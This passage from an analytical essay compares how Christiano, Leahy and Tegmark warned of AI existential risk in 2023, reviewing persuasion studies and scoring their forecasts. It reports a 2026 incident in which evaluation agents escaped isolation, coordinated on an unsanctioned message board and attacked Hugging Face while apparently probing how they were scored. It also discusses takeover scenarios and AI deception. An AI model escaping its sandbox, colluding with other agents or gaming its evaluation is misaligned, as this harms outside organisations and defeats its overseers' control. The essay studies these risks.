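Ordinary listeners left much less evidence of their reactions than journalists did. Nobody responded on the web page of Hoffman's newsletter, but this means little because the hosts had been asking for reactions on Discord.

Most of the reactions that can be dated come from specialist forums. Christiano's *My views on “doom”* (2023), the list he posted on 27 April, received 38 comments and a score of 252 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky created. Some members' votes count for more than others, so the score is not the number of people who voted. Unlike the press, readers there checked his figures against one another and compared them with their own.

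The person who posted *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the numbers easier to understand as diagrams. They asked readers for corrections and asked which estimates they disagreed with. One commenter called the post "prime work" and quick to read, which is praise for the diagrams but doesn't show whether the commenter agreed with Christiano's estimates.

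These readers had chosen to spend time on forums about this kind of subject and to open a post full of probabilities. Their comments show that some people could use Christiano's numbers as he intended, but not how common that was. The same caution applies to Tegmark's interview, because listeners who were indifferent to it would have left no record. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum thought the interview worth summarising, while the sociologist Mark Carrigan was annoyed enough to write about what he took to be its silence on capitalism.

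Even a large collection of comments could misrepresent an audience. If a fifth of listeners found a guest convincing, and they were five times as likely as the rest to comment, more than half of the comments would come from them. If angry listeners were more likely to comment instead, the same audience would look hostile.

Leahy and Greenberg argued about public opinion during their interview. Greenberg said that most people did not think the threat was near, and Leahy replied that this view came from a bubble in the technology industry, where people had an incentive not to believe in the threat. He said that anyone on the street, once they understood the situation, would want the government to shut AI development down. Greenberg partly agreed. He said that people he had shown ChatGPT to were often amazed and a little disturbed, and that he had heard others ask why anyone was building AI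 at all. But he doubted that the average person expected AI to kill everyone, certainly not soon.

Greenberg and Leahy were both generalising from people they had happened to meet. Greenberg's account is more believable because he described what people did when they saw the technology themselves. Leahy imagined explaining the situation to a stranger and then asking whether it was good and should continue, which would lead the stranger towards the answer he expected.

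## What studies show about hedged, urgent and policy-minded speakers

None of the studies described here compared the three men's podcasts. To do that, researchers would have to assign people at random to hear Christiano, Leahy or Tegmark, then ask everyone the same questions before the interview, right after it and some months later. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, listed podcasts among the formats that researchers still needed to test.

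The closest evidence comes from a public debate, surveys about articles and short videos, and experiments on how people react to uncertain numbers. These studies measured different things. A listener may believe a warning, trust or like the speaker, or act on the warning, and any one of these can happen without the others.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the day Leahy's interview with Greenberg came out, Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in the Munk Debate that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The audience at the Canadian event votes before and after the debate.

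Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67% of the audience agreed with Tegmark and Bengio before the debate, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for second votes by email. They first reported that agreement had fallen to 61%, then corrected this to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners by three points.

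A three-point fall is too small to show that Tegmark put people off. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email. If 300 had, and they were a random sample of the audience, chance could have moved the figure by about five points either way. Tegmark and Bengio also began with more supporters to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched for no particular reason, 6.7% of the audience would have left their side and 3.3% would have joined it, a fall of 3.4 points. But the vote is evidence against a large effect in their favour, since almost everyone had said they were open to changing their minds.

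Von Wendt, who agreed with Tegmark, speculated that LeCun had benefited from sitting next to Mitchell. She dismissed the danger completely, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but said people would keep it under control, so he may have seemed moderate by comparison. Christiano may have had the same advantage on Bankless. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought Tegmark had argued so badly that they wished he hadn't been invited, but still moved towards the view of Bengio, who was on Tegmark's side.

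The debate is a poor guide to how Fridman's listeners reacted, because Tegmark had six minutes for his opening statement, two opponents answered it, and the motion was about the danger, not the pause.

### Articles and short videos

The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people in December 2022 and again in April 2023. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the earlier study, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterward.

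A CNN video did especially well, and two readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why. One credited the reputation of Stephen Hawking, whose warning the video reported. The other replied that an article mostly about Hawking had not done unusually well, and that most of the video was an interview with the author James Barrat, who spoke very smoothly. The survey results can't show who was right because the items differed in speaker, argument, length and outlet all at once. Comparing Leahy's listeners with Christiano's would raise the same problem.

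In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, with 50 people for each.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
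| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on a warning from an AI "godfather" | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's essay moved estimates almost three times as far as the other essay in the same magazine. Readers evidently did not dismiss him for being extreme, which is encouraging for a speaker like Leahy. But each essay had only 50 readers, so large changes by a few people could account for much of the gap. Despite this gap, the two essays raised concern by the same amount.

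More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. The researchers thought trusted outlets were more persuasive, although the Fox video affected participants' estimates of risk as much as *The Economist* did. If they are right, podcasts should be persuasive, because most regular listeners already trust the host.

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked whether laboratories should adopt the six-month pause that Tegmark's institute had proposed a few weeks earlier. On average, "yes" answers rose from 24% to 39% and "no" answers fell from 39% to 27%; the rest answered "maybe". Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. After watching or reading Russell or Marcus, who both argued for a pause, 54% said the laboratories should stop.

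This is the best evidence here for Tegmark's approach, since many people accepted a specific demand soon after hearing the reasons for it. But the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the outlet, not the speaker, so the surveys do not show whether Russell or Marcus lost credibility by backing a policy. The surveys also do not show that a modest demand works better. Participants rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, and their ratings rose by 1.5 points out of 10 for both Russell's moderate proposal and Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown.

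All these figures probably overstate the lasting effect. The researchers had no control group and took the second measurement immediately. Participants answered the same question before and after reading a warning, so they could guess what the survey was about. A commenter on Otto's summary also warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, were unusually liberal and well educated.

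### Whether uncertainty costs trust

Christiano's style depends on listeners accepting a number that comes with a range and a warning. The most useful research on this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

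People noticed the uncertainty in both cases. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by three quarters of a standard deviation, a substantial drop, while the small drop with the range could have been chance. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people who wrote the report, but this effect did not appear in a second experiment.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with Covid statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told 10,519 people in twelve countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some participants also saw a range of 10 to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, but vague statements of uncertainty could lower both. A further study of 2,309 people in Britain included predictions of future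 deaths, which are closer to what Christiano offered, and the range again made very little difference.

These results suggest that Christiano lost little trust by saying 10 to 20%, and that Leahy gained little by not giving ranges. Kerr and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which single hedging words, such as "around" or "possibly", did not affect how credible people found a statement. So when Bove omitted "something like" from Christiano's estimate, he made the quotation less accurate but probably not more convincing.

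Christiano's general warnings, such as when he told Patel that "all these numbers are pretty made up", are much closer to the vague sentence than to the range. The experiments suggest that such warnings would lower trust somewhat in the forecast, and perhaps in him. He could reduce that loss by saying how far off he might be, as he did in his written list.

However, Kerr and colleagues describe another study of the pandemic in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future deaths instead of a single figure. Reactions also vary between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An average effect close to zero can therefore include some listeners who admire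 a hedging speaker and others who distrust him.

Results about unemployment, which statisticians can measure, also may not apply to AI takeover. People can trust a number without caring about it, and none of these experiments tested whether a hedged warning leads people to act.

### Fear and hope

A randomised experiment comes closer to testing Leahy's style. Johanna ran it for her Oxford master's dissertation and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one began with the dangers and ended with the remedies.

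The fearful article raised readers' perception of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave existential risk the top rating on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause. But readers found it less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Support seemed to depend more on how well people thought regulation would work than on how afraid they were. That link is weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because Johanna did not randomly assign people's beliefs about whether regulation works. People who already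 liked regulation may have been more inclined to say it would be effective.

If her results also hold for podcasts, Leahy would make listeners more worried than the other two would, but lose some credibility for it. His remark that it was "already basically too late" would be a mistake if he wanted support for regulation, though his insistence that people could still coordinate would help. Tegmark's examples of treaties and the pause in genetic research would work in his favor, because they gave listeners reasons to think limits could work. The mixed article most resembles Christiano's appearance on Bankless, because he too moved from dangers to remedies. That article had less effect on perceived risk than the fearful article and more than the hopeful one.

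Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She warned that she had run too many tests without firm hypotheses. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months, but she did not check whether they did.

### Objections and authorities

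AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls that show why Leahy's replies to Greenberg's objections matter. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the first poll, of 40 people, each argument came with a list of counterarguments; 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. The main poll of 500 people left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

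Greenberg's listeners also heard the objections, but they heard Leahy reply to each one, while the readers of the first poll got no replies. So the result suggests that an interviewer's objections can cancel a warning's effect if the guest answers them badly or not at all. Leahy may have lost more listeners by declining to describe how AI would end the world than by swearing.

Participants also rated how compelling the argument was, but these ratings were a very poor guide to whether it had changed their minds. One person gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The researchers had included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and it ranked third for how compelling it was.

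The appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but half the participants had already put the chance at 11% or higher. A reader suggested that the experts' figure had led them to lower their estimates. Christiano's 10 to 20% could similarly alarm a listener who had never considered the danger but reassure one who had just heard Yudkowsky.

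Appeals to authority also failed to persuade some people in later research. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes tests in which liberal and conservative Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. One message, tested in July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how, that summer, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible.

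Engagious changed other parts of the message at the same time and gives no sample size, so the incident may not explain the whole result. Still, the result supports Leahy's habit of describing things that had already happened, such as a man giving a language model control of his computer. It gives less support to Tegmark's long list of famous signatories and to Patel's introduction of Christiano as someone whom governments consult. In 2023, none of the three speakers had an incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face to describe.

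### An hour with a willing audience

The closest match to a long interview is a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections much as Greenberg had with Leahy, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that 89 of roughly 180 people completed both before and after the event.

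The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not move at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down, and those who knew least moved most:

| How much people already knew | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
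| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

On this evidence, a blunt speaker can persuade newcomers even when the interviewer raises objections, provided he gets to answer them. Few Bankless listeners knew the subject, so they probably changed their views more than people who had followed the arguments for years. The Harvard audience also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers. Someone who admires Christiano might object that an hour's talk is little basis for certainty.

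The study has weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, there was no control group, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If all of them had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Above all, nobody gave the same audience a hedged version of the talk, so the study does not show that bluntness caused the rise.

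Half the Harvard audience started with an estimate of about 50% or more, far above the 11% in the AI Impacts polls, and they had given up an evening to be there. Podcast audiences select themselves even more strongly, because a listener can stop at any moment. Anyone who reaches the third hour of Christiano's interview with Patel probably likes hedged technical talk already, so a survey of those who finished would make his style look more effective than it is. Long interviews could also work better than short texts, because a guest has time to correct misunderstandings and listeners get to know him. The Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles and videos tended to raise awareness more, but its videos were all much shorter than three hours.

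### From belief to action

All three men wanted action, but most of the studies measure only beliefs and intentions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) at least asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Each person saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

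That result is discouraging for Leahy, who wanted ordinary people in pubs to demand action because AI could kill everyone. But the method only ranks messages against one another. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been powerful, so the ranking is compatible with the Observatory's finding that warnings of extinction increase support for a pause. The researchers also wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public, and a short slogan leaves a speaker no room to explain an unfamiliar danger. They add that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the pause letter and the May 2023 statement, which is some evidence from people's behaviour and not just their survey answers.

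In three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had 10,800 people read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading headlines about catastrophe. As far as the public is concerned, this answers critics of the pause letter, who had feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Politicians, who have limited time for AI, might still neglect one problem while they deal with another.

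People may also support a policy without accepting the speaker's reason for it. Engagious found that participants backed six specific measures, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation". Tegmark's specific request had an advantage over a general call for government to step in, but some people may have supported it because they were worried about jobs, not catastrophe.

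The Existential Risk Observatory's later surveys show little sign that the podcasts and letters of 2023 greatly changed what the wider public believed. In each survey, about 300 Americans listed the three most likely causes of human extinction, in response to a question that didn't mention AI. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 12% named AI in April 2023 and 15% a year later, a difference that could be chance. The figure reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% during 2026. The Observatory attributes this rise to faster progress in AI and to incidents that summer.

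## How far their forecasts differed, and how they have fared

Christiano and Leahy published forecasts in 2023 that were almost the same on some questions. Their figures do not show that Leahy thought disaster much more likely than Christiano did, though someone who heard all three interviews that year might reasonably have guessed so.

| | Christiano | Leahy | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | No number | No number |
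| Mass death | 20% that most people die within ten years of powerful AI | "More than" 10% that everyone dies, unless AGI development stops | "Probably" everyone; no number |
| Date | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for a Dyson sphere | Close; no date | "Pretty soon"; no date |
| Time from human-level AI to AI far beyond people | A couple of years | A few years at most, perhaps two | No number |
| Difficulty of alignment | "Very little idea" how serious the problem is | "Extremely, extremely hard" | Unsolved, but mathematical proof might help |

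### The chance of disaster

Leahy did not give Greenberg a probability in June. In October, he and his Conjecture colleague Gabriel Alfour wrote in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that there was "more than a 10% chance we all die" unless AGI progress stopped. In April, Christiano had published his estimates of a 22% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of most people dying.

Leahy was talking about everyone dying, while Christiano's 20% is for the death of more than half of humanity. Leahy also assumed that development would continue, whereas Christiano allowed for whatever precautions people would take. AI systems ruling over a living but powerless humanity would count towards Christiano's 22% but not Leahy's 10%.

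Even so, Christiano could probably have accepted Leahy's sentence, because he too probably put the chance of nearly everyone dying above 10%. He told a reader that his 20% was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die, averaged over all outcomes. If the disasters behind that 20% typically killed 60% of people, they would add only 12 points to the average. For the average to be near 20%, they would have to kill almost everyone, or smaller disasters would have to add many more deaths.

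The speakers' tone was therefore a poor guide to their forecasts. A reader who compared Leahy's 10% with the "50-50 chance of doom" that Fortune (2023) quoted from Christiano's Bankless interview would have taken Christiano for the alarmist. Even one close follower of the subject, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50% before reading his April list, which put it at 46%.

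But "more than 10%" is a minimum, which someone could truthfully say whether they believed 11% or 95%. Some indirect evidence of what Leahy believed comes from April 2023, when Conjecture (2023) asked its staff for the chance that people would fail to control AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Of the 22 who answered, nobody said less than 10%. The median was 70% and the average 59%. On a second question, which also covered people using AI to do harm, the median was 80%.

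The closest figure on Christiano's list is his 22% for takeover, less than a third of the staff's median. The survey set no time limit. It was also anonymous, so Leahy's own answer, if he gave one, is unknown. But his language to Greenberg fits 70% better than 10%. He said that if things continued on their current path it was "game over", with no good outcome. He may well have been more pessimistic than Christiano, but listeners could not tell that from his published figure, which was more cautious than the way he talked.

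Tegmark may have made the gloomiest statement of the three on the Swedish radio programme *Sommar* on 1 August 2023. He said he believed that the AI that people were trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Taken literally, "probably" means more than 50%. The commentator Mathias Sundin later quoted this in the magazine Quillette as a promise of certain doom. Haggstrom (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, replied that "probably" expresses uncertainty and that Sundin had left out the hopeful parts of the programme.

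Within half a minute, Tegmark asked what people could do to change direction. He compared human extinction through AI to a child cycling over a cliff despite repeated warnings, and said that a superintelligence under human control would quickly find cures for all diseases. Haggstrom is right that this is not a prediction of certain doom. It is still unclear whether Tegmark meant "probably" as an estimate of what would happen, or only of what would happen if nobody changed course. Giving a number would not have settled this unless he had also said whether it assumed that nobody changed course.

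Telangana Today's *50 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity* (2023), a report based partly on the Daily Mail, attributes the figure in its headline to Tegmark. The only "half" in its quotations from him is the share of other species that humans have exterminated, so the article is weak evidence that he ever gave those odds. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) cited other people's estimates, pointing out that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more.

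### How fast, and by what route

Christiano's and Leahy's forecasts were closest on speed. Christiano thought it might take a couple of years to get from AI that does human jobs to a civilisation that could build a Dyson sphere. Leahy told Greenberg that AI would leave humans behind as humans had left chimps behind. That had taken humans perhaps a few hundred thousand years, he said, but "for us, it might be two years".

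Leahy said that the change might be slow or fast but would take no more than a few years. Christiano broke the question into parts for Patel. One part was whether AI systems would improve their own software so quickly that progress would accelerate without any new chips. For this to continue, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double what the AI researchers could then produce. Christiano thought it was about 50-50 whether this was possible at all. He said he would give some very fast scenario a 20 or 30% chance, and guessed that Shulman would give it 60%.

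Their accounts of how people might lose control were also similar. Leahy thought AI might take over the economy, manipulate people and end up controlling governments. In Christiano's typical bad outcome, AI systems write most of the code and run businesses that deal mainly with other AI systems, until people understand little of what is happening. Then something goes visibly wrong, and either people correct it or the failures multiply quickly, perhaps ending in something like an ordinary coup by systems that already run the army.

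Christiano's best guess was that competition would keep people from turning the AI off, since a country in the middle of a war could not shut down its own robot army. Leahy had told Greenberg much the same about companies whose share prices depended on AI. Christiano also expected the AI systems to have human helpers. He said some people would be sceptical of the danger, and others might accept a takeover if it was unclear whether it would kill anyone.

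They differed more on what would happen to people after an AI takeover. Leahy compared humanity to ants in the way of a dam. Christiano thought AI systems would have only a weak incentive to kill people, because they could take nearly everything people owned and destroy people's ability to fight while killing only a small fraction of them. When Patel brought up Yudkowsky's point that an AI could use people's atoms, Christiano answered that "there are not many atoms in humans". An AI would not need to care much about people to leave them alive. This disagreement is about how many people would die, not who would be in control, so it gives little reason to worry less about a takeover.

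### Whether disaster is the default

They disagreed most about what would happen if people made no special effort to prevent disaster. Leahy expected disaster by default and thought a good outcome would require people to change course. Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI systems at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and 15% with realistic efforts.

Christiano explained the 50% in replies to readers of his April list. He imagined that developers sold AI to police forces and armies, and that governments passed no new laws against it. Even then, he said, companies might solve the problem because they wanted a good product, or because some of their employees and leaders were modestly concerned. When a reader objected that many firms would not be careful, Christiano replied that it was unclear whether a mixture of cautious and careless firms would lead to a takeover.

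Another reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would be if every alignment researcher quit. He answered that his predictions were "not very related" to any alignment research then under way. They depended mostly on how hard the problem would turn out to be, which nobody knew. It was unclear whether trained systems would learn to deceive people, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, and how much useful intellectual work AI would do before it became able to take over.

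Leahy thought he knew roughly how hard the alignment problem was. He told Greenberg that he had no idea how to build an aligned system, or even where to start. Christiano distrusted such confidence, whether people thought the problem was hard or easy.

People can hold these two views and still give the same overall chance of disaster. Suppose one person thinks disaster is certain unless governments stop development, and that there is an 80% chance they will stop it. Another thinks there is a 40% chance that the problem is hard, and that if it is, ordinary efforts will fail half the time. Both should put the chance of disaster at 20%. But the first will want to devote almost all their resources to persuading governments, while the second will also want to find out how hard the problem is. Leahy and Christiano differed in this way, so their advice could differ much more than their published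 numbers.

Patel asked Christiano whether people could write rules of reasoning that would let them check a superintelligent system's conclusions without understanding every step. Christiano gave about a 5% chance to versions ambitious enough to solve alignment. Leahy and Tegmark put their hopes in related ideas, Leahy in a record of the system's reasoning and Tegmark in mathematical proof. The 5% does not apply directly to Leahy's plan, which was for systems limited to human methods. Christiano was more hopeful about a cruder approach, in which developers would examine a system's internal activity, rerun the system many times and compare its answers. He thought this would more likely than not reveal whether the system was lying, provided developers had not accidentally trained it to lie well.

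### Christiano's timeline

Christiano gave a 15% chance of a Dyson sphere by 2030, which would require AI to be doing human jobs by roughly late 2026 or 2027. He said in October 2023 that he had no trend to extrapolate from. METR, an independent evaluator that began as the testing team at his Alignment Research Center, has since identified one.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would manage a month of full-time work, about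 167 hours, by September 2027.

That is within the period Christiano's early scenario required, although finishing half of a set of well-defined tasks is not the same as holding a job. The result also weakens his main technical reason for expecting delay, which was that the cost of training might rise in proportion to the length of the task. The cost may have risen, but it has not stopped developers.

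The physical part of the forecast is much further behind. A billionfold increase in energy use is about thirty doublings, so energy use would have to double every seven weeks from now to get there by the end of 2030. Nobody can judge the 15% forecast yet, but a Dyson sphere by 2030 looks very unlikely, and much less likely than AI that does most human work by then.

Christiano raised his forecasts over time. He told Patel that in 2011 he had expected no "insane AI" for ten years, and after that a chance of about 1% a year, which comes to roughly a fifth by 2040. In 2019 he put the chance by 2040 at 25 or 30%. By 2023 his figure was 40%, and he said it should probably be higher. An unbiased forecaster should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so these successive increases suggest that he began too low and, as he said himself, changed his mind too slowly.

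He also backed a forecast with his own money, telling Patel that he had kept betting against the chip designer Nvidia since about 2016 and had been "destroyed on that bet". He still thought the company very expensive at about a trillion dollars, and said the case against it had become easier to make. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth five trillion dollars. He had correctly expected AI to become very important but underestimated how much investors would pay for Nvidia.

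### Leahy's agents

Leahy expected the world to end because of systems like AutoGPT, once engineers had made them more capable. Engineers have since made them more capable, as he predicted. He also said that people would connect such systems to everything they could, as fast as possible.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had become dangerous in the ordinary sense that they attacked an outside organisation without permission.

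On Clearer Thinking, Leahy emphasised the danger from people on Twitter whom he called nihilists. He said they were already trying to use AutoGPT to kill as many people as possible. He did not expect them to be clever enough to build AGI, but warned that no safety plan could depend on such people not existing. The attack on Hugging Face instead came from inside a leading company's own test, and METR did not find that anyone had told the agents to do it.

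METR thought the agents acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which resembles a scenario Christiano had described to Patel. In that scenario, a developer trains a system to get high scores on many tasks. The system learns to work out what would earn a high score, and in a new situation it looks for ways to influence the scoring itself, even if it can predict that people would object. Christiano said GPT-4 could produce only weak examples of this and thought it plausible that GPT-5 would produce compelling ones. The METR case, from July 2026, cannot show whether he was right about GPT-5, but it is a compelling example and came within three years of his forecast.

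The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the scoring worked, which falls short of Christiano's worst case, a system that seizes control of the scoring. Still, the incident supports Leahy's claim that systems trained for high scores would push harder than people expected, and Christiano's account of why. It is much weaker evidence on their main disagreement, because it shows that the problem is real but not that it is hard to fix.

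### Tegmark on programmers and China

Tegmark warned that AI threatened programmers' jobs, which has proved partly true for the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include programming, was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI had displaced workers on a large scale. The evidence so far supports Tegmark if he meant that AI would make it harder to start a career, but not if he meant that most programmers would lose their jobs.

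The same result bears on Christiano's forecast, which gave even odds that a model smart enough to do people's jobs would still need a lot of tedious work before it could take them over. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, yet most programmers still had jobs. In software, at least, the ability seems to have arrived before the replacement of workers, which may not happen.

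Tegmark was more exact about China, saying that it could not catch up during a six-month pause. The American companies never paused, so his claim was never tested, but their lead in 2023 was large enough that he was probably right. The claim would be much harder to defend today. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

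If American companies stopped for six months now and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese models would catch up in about three months. Chinese progress might slow without American models to learn from, and American companies have stronger unreleased models. But Tegmark could no longer defend a pause by American companies alone with the answer he gave Fridman. He would need his other argument, that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control, or an agreement that included China.

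### Claims nobody can score

Leahy gave a rough date for one forecast, but the forecast was almost impossible to get wrong. He told Greenberg that at least one of three things would happen within the next couple of years: powerful agents would kill everyone, progress would slow down or come under government control, or a laboratory would build what he called a proto-aligned system. Such a system would do useful work if its owners followed the safety manual and dangerous things if they were careless. Three and a half years later, powerful agents have not killed everyone, and METR's figures show no slowdown. That leaves the proto-aligned system, which he described loosely enough to fit many of today's models.

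If it does fit them, another of Leahy's predictions has failed. He said that if anyone released such a system openly, people would strip out the safety measures and everyone would die. By Raschka's estimate, anyone can now download a model about as good as the best public ones were three months ago. Leahy could reply that he meant something more powerful. He could say the same about his warning that everyone would be dead within about six months of someone turning on a sufficiently powerful unaligned agent. He never said how powerful the agent had to be, so any agent that people survive can be dismissed as too weak.

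His forecast that each two-year period would bring at least as much progress as the one before has held up well on METR's measure. But anything that grows at a steady percentage adds more in each period than in the last, so the forecast would have succeeded even if AI had improved much more slowly.

Christiano's numbers are easier to score once the date arrives. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If 2030 ends without a Dyson sphere, his 15% will score 0.0225, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. If humanity survives, Leahy's "more than 10%" could score anything from 0.01 to nearly 1, depending on what he believed. The central forecasts of all three men are also hard to score because no one would survive to score a correct prediction of extinction.

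Style only partly explains how easy the forecasts were to check. Christiano tended to give a probability and a date, which made his easier to check, but when he said GPT-5 might show "compelling examples", he left others to decide what counted as compelling. Tegmark's claim about China had a time limit but no probability, and people could check it fairly well. They could also check Leahy's blunt prediction that people would hook AI up to whatever they could, because he had said what people would do.

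## The October 2023 dispute over hedging and honesty

In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour publicly accused Christiano of keeping quiet about what he believed. The dispute was about the responsible scaling policies (RSPs) that Christiano was promoting. The accusation appeared in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which is listed under 24 October on LessWrong's *Honesty* page. Patel released his long interview with Christiano a week later.

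### The accusation

Leahy and Alfour had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on AGI, and kept hearing the same reasoning. These people said a halt would be great but was not going to happen, so they would support something achievable. They would not tell outright lies, but they would avoid saying anything so extreme that they lost influence. Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention.

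Leahy and Alfour's newest example was RSPs. They claimed that many safety researchers privately thought AGI progress would already have stopped in a saner world, but supported RSPs much more loudly. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to carry on. They complained that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had used RSPs to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Christiano's Alignment Research Center had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground". They wrote that "the loudest silence is from Paul Christiano" and that others were using his RSPs to make scaling look safe.

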